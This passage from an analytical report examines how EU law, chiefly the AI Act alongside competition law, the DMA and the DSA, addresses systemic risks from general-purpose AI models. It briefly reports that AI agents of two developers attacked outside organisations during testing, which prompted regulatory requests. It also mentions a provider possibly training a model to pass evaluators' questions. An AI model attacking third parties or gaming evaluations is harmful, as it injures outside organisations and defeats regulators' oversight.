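**Evaluations.** Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself, or to appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it received was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access for these tests can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own staff have.

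The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This matters for political questions, because a provider that saw the questions could train the model to answer them well. The decision can set a minimum speed too, which an evaluator would need to test hundreds of wordings in 24 languages.

**Required measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

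The need for an evaluation makes slow risks harder to address. An evaluation examines the model, but a hospital's dependence on that model results largely from the hospital's own software and staff. For homogenisation, evaluators could show that the model's answers are uniform, but not that users' opinions have converged.

**Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

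3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than that. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in theory be fined 15% of it. When setting the fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

A provider that never assessed an obvious systemic risk has broken Article 55 and can be fined even if no one was harmed. But the maximum fine may do little to deter a smaller firm. In the earlier example, 600 captive businesses together paid €15 million more a year after the price rise, so one year of the extra payments would cover the maximum fine.

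Article 94 gives providers procedural rights throughout the process. Under the implementing regulation, a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, but it would struggle to show urgency for a change that takes years. The Commission may also reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from the model change significantly, which suits slow risks better than interim measures do.

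### Signing the Code or staying out

In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission says that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that have not signed have to show compliance in other ways. The Commission suggests that these providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

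The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signatories to the Code of Practice have agreed to draw on a list of examples that includes concentration of power. Meta has not signed, so the AI Office would have to argue directly from Article 55 that Meta should have considered this risk.

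### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers before it had enforcement powers. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after 2 August, using formal powers only where the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also dated the requests to that week.

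Sources differ on how many providers received the requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the total at more than 30, while Euractiv applies that figure only to the questions about copyright. The Commission sent separate questions on safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models but has not said how many. Euractiv's version is more reliable because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen. She said that some providers had not received the request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

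The safety questions covered how providers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can ignore a "simple" request without being fined, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Euractiv, the Commission would similarly send a second request here before fining anyone for not replying.

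OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents had attacked outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their risk assessment.

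The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although news reports often call this an investigation. On that date, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission might open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92, required a measure or imposed a fine.

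Because the incidents happened during testing, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This matters for concentration of power because a company could gain a self-reinforcing research lead from a model it never sells, and a broad reading of these exemptions would make that lead much harder for the AI Office to examine.

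### Whether any request has touched the three risks

The letters are confidential, and no published account of the requests mentions concentration of power, ideological homogenisation or lagging social adaptation. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. One of these could have been about a social risk, but nothing suggests that it was.

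The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the four specified risks as priorities, along with threats to fundamental rights. Those threats could include homogenisation if someone argued that it restricts access to information.

Some of the AI Office's work relates to the three risks. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Self-improving AI could also give one company a lasting lead, though the meeting's other subjects suggest the panel was mainly concerned with control. Uuk reports that the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice, and such advice could cover emotional dependence.

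The requests about outside evaluators and monitoring may be useful beyond their original purpose. An evaluator with access to a model to test its security could also ask the model about rent control, if the terms of access allow it.

### Staff, complaints and the criticism

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that uses the new powers. The two figures probably count slightly different groups. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times either figure, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. The Commission plans to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models and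 aims to have it working by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on others to report problems. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says that downstream providers can complain that a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, but must identify themselves. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused provider can get access to the file. The businesses that depend most on the example model are therefore the least likely to complain about it.

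Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool for certain AI systems, but PPC Land notes that it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Someone who thinks the example model is narrowing public debate has no dedicated way to report it.

People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that they should get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and that EU law has protected them against retaliation for such reports since 2 August. This is the most promising of the three channels for exposing abuse of power inside a company, because an employee may be the only person who knows that an executive has ordered a secret change to a model.

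Critics want the AI Office to do more, and sooner. In November, Pour Demain and other groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawal. According to Uuk, they also objected that the strictest duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify those declarations.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, particularly one that normally has to ask for information before it can test compliance. The objection about verification is stronger, because a well-written report can still rest on badly chosen evidence. A faster procedure would also achieve little for slow social risks unless the AI Office started asking about them.

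### Questions for an inspector

For each risk, an inspector could begin by asking the company what result would have made it decide differently, when it set the limit, and who outside the company checked the evidence. The inspector could also begin by asking what the company has measured since release and how it has changed.

**Concentration of power**

- How did you choose the customers whose ability to switch you tested, and which of them could not leave within a year?
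- Which hospitals, public bodies and other essential services use the model, and what would each do if it were unavailable for 19 days?
- Do competing customers get new versions on the same date and terms?
- How much better at AI research is your best internal model than the best one you sell?
- Who can change the model specification or order an exception, and who could refuse?

**Ideological homogenisation**

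- Which disputed questions did you test, in which languages, and who chose them?
- How varied are the answers, as well as where they lie on average?
- Do they change when the model knows something about the user's politics?
- How similar are they to the answers of competing models?
- If you found no effect on users' opinions, how small a fall in the spread could your study have detected?

**Adaptation lag**

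- In which occupations are your customers automating work fastest, and when did you first notice?
- Which public bodies did you tell, and how many months later?
- What would count as an adequate response, and did you decide that before looking at the data?
- How many of the job losses would have happened without your model?
- Do you follow the same users over time to detect growing dependence, and what finding would make you change the product?

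## Using other EU rules where the systemic-risk duties do not reach

Article 55 binds each provider only for its own models, so a provider could answer all of an inspector's questions well and still leave much of the risk in place. Its customers may depend just as heavily on a cloud company, its users may get the same view of rent control from three other chatbots, and a ministry decides when to open a retraining scheme for workers. Other EU laws apply to platforms, mergers, employers and governments, and cover some of what Article 55 leaves out.

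### Competition law and the WhatsApp case

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance alone is lawful. The Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and identify an abuse, such as cutting off a rival's access or charging excessive prices. It can then order the company to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

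The Commission is using this power against Meta. On 15 October 2025, Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, which left only its own assistant there. The Commission opened a case that December. In March 2026, Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered this as bad in practice as the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, and its investigation continues.

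Such an interim order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had issued only one other under its current procedural rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order against Meta lasts until June 2029 or the end of the case, and that Meta said it would appeal. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

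Meta objected that "some of the largest companies in the world", including OpenAI, would get a paid product for free. The objection has some merit with regard to concentration of power, because although the order stops Meta from using WhatsApp to favour its own assistant, the market for models could become more concentrated if most WhatsApp users then choose ChatGPT. The Commission replied that smaller companies and newcomers also need the access, and that they could be gone before a normal case ends.

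Article 102 TFEU would probably not help the 600 captive customers of the example model. The model's provider has about 10% of the market, and the Commission has generally regarded dominance as unlikely below about 40%. To rely on it, the customers would have to persuade the Commission that they form a separate market.

The Data Act, an EU law on access to data, may help some customers switch model providers. It requires providers of cloud-type services to remove obstacles to switching, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. It is debatable whether selling access to a model counts as such a service. Even if it does, a customer who moves their data would still have to adapt to another model.

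### Mergers that are not quite mergers

Merger control lets the Commission act before a market becomes concentrated. It applies when one company gains lasting control of another and both are large enough. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have EU turnover above €250 million. The Commission can block the deal or attach conditions, such as selling part of the business.

Large companies have often gained influence over AI developers without gaining control in this sense. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but the Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of the company.

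EU merger rules can also miss deals involving start-ups with little turnover. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its models. The Commission regarded this as equivalent to a merger, but Inflection's turnover was far below the EU thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, then withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in an unrelated case, Illumina, that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself.

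EU countries whose own law lets them call in smaller deals for review can still refer those deals to the Commission. Italy did so with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved in December 2024.

A long cloud contract or a small shareholding normally falls outside merger control, although a developer that cannot train its next model without one supplier's chips may be as dependent on that supplier as a subsidiary is on its parent. The Commission could examine such a contract under Article 101 TFEU, which bans agreements that restrict competition, but it would have to prove the restriction in each case.

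### The Digital Markets Act, assistants and cloud computing

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest digital platforms, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first. It covers a fixed list of "core platform services", such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reported seven gatekeepers with 23 such services in April 2026, found the law "fit for purpose" and proposed no changes. None of these services was a virtual assistant or a cloud service.

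The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

- It has had an annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has met those user figures in each of the last three years.

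The example model has enough business users to meet the threshold in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but 5 million too few end users. Its provider would fall outside the DMA even with 50 million end users, because a general-purpose model is not a core platform service. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, notes that the DMA does not cover stand-alone AI products, however important, unless they fit an existing category.

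Some AI services might fall under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission's *DMA Review* explains that the Act may already cover an AI feature built into a gatekeeper's designated service, and that the Commission will consider designating some AI services as virtual assistants. ChatGPT could also qualify as a search engine. The European Parliament (2026) notes that generative AI and AI-driven assistants are reshaping market structures and users' access, but the Commission has not yet designated any of these services.

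The DMA already benefits rival AI assistants through the duties it places on Google. On 16 July 2026 the EU ordered Google to open Android to competing AI companies and share search data, according to ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) reports that Google must give competing assistants anonymised search data by the end of 2026 and access to Android's system features on equal terms with its own Gemini by June 2027.

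The Commission next turned to cloud computing. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Both had stayed below the numerical thresholds, partly because cloud companies sell mainly to businesses and individual users are hard to count, so the Commission had to investigate their market position instead. It opened the cases in November 2025 and gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

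The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI reinforces the two companies' position. The companies have six months to comply. They must then let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and may not stop them from switching between software they use through the companies' clouds. A hospital that uses the example model through Azure might then find it easier to try a competing model there.

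Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, points out that few of the Digital Markets Act's other duties were written with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether those duties suit it. They would not have prevented the Microsoft outage of 12 to 14 November, which disrupted healthcare, schools and policing, because few organisations could move to another cloud in two days.

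### Public money

Competition rules can open existing services to rivals, but they cannot create new suppliers. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an Nvidia H100, five gigafactories would provide computing power equal to about 3% of the world's AI total at the end of 2025. Newer chips are considerably faster, but the world total is also growing quickly. The whole fund would cover roughly six months of Anthropic's spending on computing at its recent rate.

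Investment on that scale could give European researchers and smaller developers an alternative to American clouds for training models. It is too small to match that of the leading companies, and the chips would still come from the same few manufacturers.

The EU also supports OpenEuroLLM, a project with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for all the official EU languages. These models could give Europeans a wider range of answers, provided that people use them and their developers do not train them on the output of the leading models.

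Public investment is the only one of these tools that would help if a foreign government ordered a model to be withdrawn. None of the tools does much to address a research lead that a company builds with a model it never sells, or an executive who secretly changes whom a model serves. Those parts of concentration of power are left to the AI Act, to the extent that it covers them.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

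For homogenisation, the nearest alternative to Article 55 is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry other people's content or help people find it. The DSA has its own systemic-risk duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues prefer its approach to the AI Act's because a service does not lose its status under the DSA when somebody builds a more advanced one. The table lists the main supervisory differences.

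| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of very large platforms and search engines |
| Meaning of systemic risk | A definition, in Article 3(65) | Four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic debate, elections and public security; health, minors and gender-based violence |
| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities? | Yes | No |
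| Must it affect the Union market? | Yes | No |
| Typical spread | From a model into products | Among a service's users |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly independent audits, and data for researchers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of turnover |

Homogenisation was hardest to fit within the AI Act's requirements on advanced capabilities and market impact, and the DSA has neither requirement. Its fundamental rights category expressly includes media pluralism. A DSA risk assessment could therefore reasonably cover a search service that sent everyone to the same three articles on rent control, regardless of how powerful the underlying model was.

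### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Its provider, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

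Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation does not clearly separate the product's functions, and that it is unsettled whether the duties cover these conversations. They see a case for including them, because OpenAI must also assess the search service's "related systems". OpenAI would then have to assess, for example, the answer a tenant gets when asking about rent caps without a web search. A narrower reading would cover only answers that draw on websites.

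A social network's existing duties under the DSA could also cover a chatbot built into it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who distinguished ChatGPT from Grok, the chatbot on X, and said the conclusion would have been different for ChatGPT if it had been part of a social network.

The example model has no DSA duties of its own, because the DSA regulates services. Its 40 million users are spread across the products of 12,000 businesses, and each product's users are counted separately. Even if the total rose to 100 million, every product might still fall below the 45 million threshold.

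The most useful consequence of ChatGPT's designation may be that researchers gain access to its data. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. Researchers could similarly study how varied ChatGPT's sources on housing are. Even with such data, they would need a randomised experiment to establish that shared answers narrow beliefs.

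The overlap between the two laws could also weaken supervision. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a designated platform or search engine meets the Act's corresponding duties if the service meets those of the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the DSA assessment also examines how the model and the platform increase each other's risks. OpenAI also sells the models behind ChatGPT to other businesses, and an assessment of a search engine would show little about how much those businesses depend on the models or what answers their products give.

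### Manipulation, labels and the media

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Authorities can order such a system off the market, and the maximum fine is 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

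A mild leaning in the example model's answers involves no such technique. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer, but its effect on opinion was so small that a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. Kommerskollegium is therefore right about the blind spot as far as this ban is concerned.

Under Article 50, providers must ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a form that computers can detect. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most of these rules have applied since August 2026. If ten newspapers draft their housing coverage with the same model, and their editors check it and take responsibility for it, none of it needs a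 label. Labels would let readers know where the text came from, but would not make the articles less similar.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism. A merger of the ten newspapers could trigger an assessment, but their decision to use one model would not. The Act also protects recognised media from arbitrary removal by very large online platforms. That protection does not cover search engines, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

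No EU rule therefore limits how similar the answers of competing chatbots may be, or requires anyone to measure their similarity. Such a limit would probably be a bad idea, since a regulator would have to decide how much chatbots should disagree on questions such as rent control. Measuring similarity would be much less intrusive, and the Commission could ask for it under the DSA and the AI Act together.

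### Rules that could shorten the adaptation lag

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, which roughly means knowing how to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Digital Omnibus relaxed this duty. The Commission had proposed that governments merely encourage such training. Even the original duty would have done little about lost jobs, because training an insurer's staff does not reach the graduates the insurer no longer hires.

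EU labour law requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The rules for collective redundancies are stricter. The employer must consult with a view to reaching agreement and must notify a public authority, normally at least 30 days before the dismissals take effect.

Gradual job losses can stay below the threshold for those stricter rules. Countries set the threshold at either 10 to 30 dismissals within 30 days, depending on the size of the workplace, or 20 within 90 days. If the 9,000 claims handlers work for 90 insurers, and each insurer dismisses 100 of them at a steady rate over 18 months, each makes between five and six dismissals in 30 days and about 17 in 90 days. None of the insurers reaches the threshold. Nor do they reach it if they stop recruiting instead, because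 that involves no dismissals.

The AI Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system at work, but the Omnibus delayed that duty until December 2027. Software that only processes insurance claims may not be high-risk.

Member states hold most of the power to shorten the wait for retraining. The EU treaties allow the Union to support education and vocational training but not to harmonise national laws in these fields. The Union can offer money, mainly through the European Social Fund Plus, which co-finances training and employment programmes. Another fund helps workers after large-scale dismissals, generally of at least 200 people. Neither fund can oblige a ministry to open a course within a year, and no EU rule sets a deadline for responding to a fall in entry-level hiring.

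A national government can act on its own, for example by paying for training before dismissals begin. But its retraining agency cannot easily find out that insurers in five other countries have started to automate the same work. The example provider's promise to warn employment services within three months would help, and the Commission could pass such warnings to all 27 governments.

### Whether the rules protect large companies

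A standard objection to the AI Act is that complying with it concentrates the market. Writing a safety framework costs about the same for a company with one million users as for one with a hundred million, so the larger company pays less per user. This advantage could shield powerful companies from competitors, even though the rules are meant to contain them.

The best-known cost figures are for the Act's rules on high-risk AI. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Companies that already had such a system would pay much less. These figures predate the rules for general-purpose models, which involve far more expensive testing by scarcer specialists.

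The same compliance cost would add proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model. Suppose, for illustration, that the systemic-risk duties cost a provider €3 million a year. The example model's main training run took 6.7 million chip-hours, which cost about €13 million at an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, so compliance would add 22%. For a company that spends €1 billion on a model, it would add 0.3%.

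The usual reply is that the heaviest duties fall on very few companies, perhaps 5 to 15, as those who drafted the Code's safety chapter estimate. A start-up that builds products on another company's model normally has none of these duties. It may even save money, because Article 53 obliges the model's provider to give it the information it needs to meet its own obligations. Training costs and access to chips are also much larger obstacles for a newcomer than paperwork.

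This reply is convincing for the leading companies and most small ones, but weaker for the few in between, such as the example model's provider. Established developers also had safety teams and frameworks before the Act required them, so their additional cost is probably lower than a newcomer's. As computing gets cheaper, more companies of modest size will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations.

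Raising the threshold would relieve them, but it would also exempt some widely used models. If lawmakers instead set separate criteria for who bears the duties, as Hacker and colleagues propose, the provider's size could be one of them. A small company with an advanced model might then get lighter duties. That would be hard to defend for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because how dangerous a model is in those areas does not depend on its provider's turnover. The provider's size is a much better guide to the three social risks, because they grow with a model's reach.
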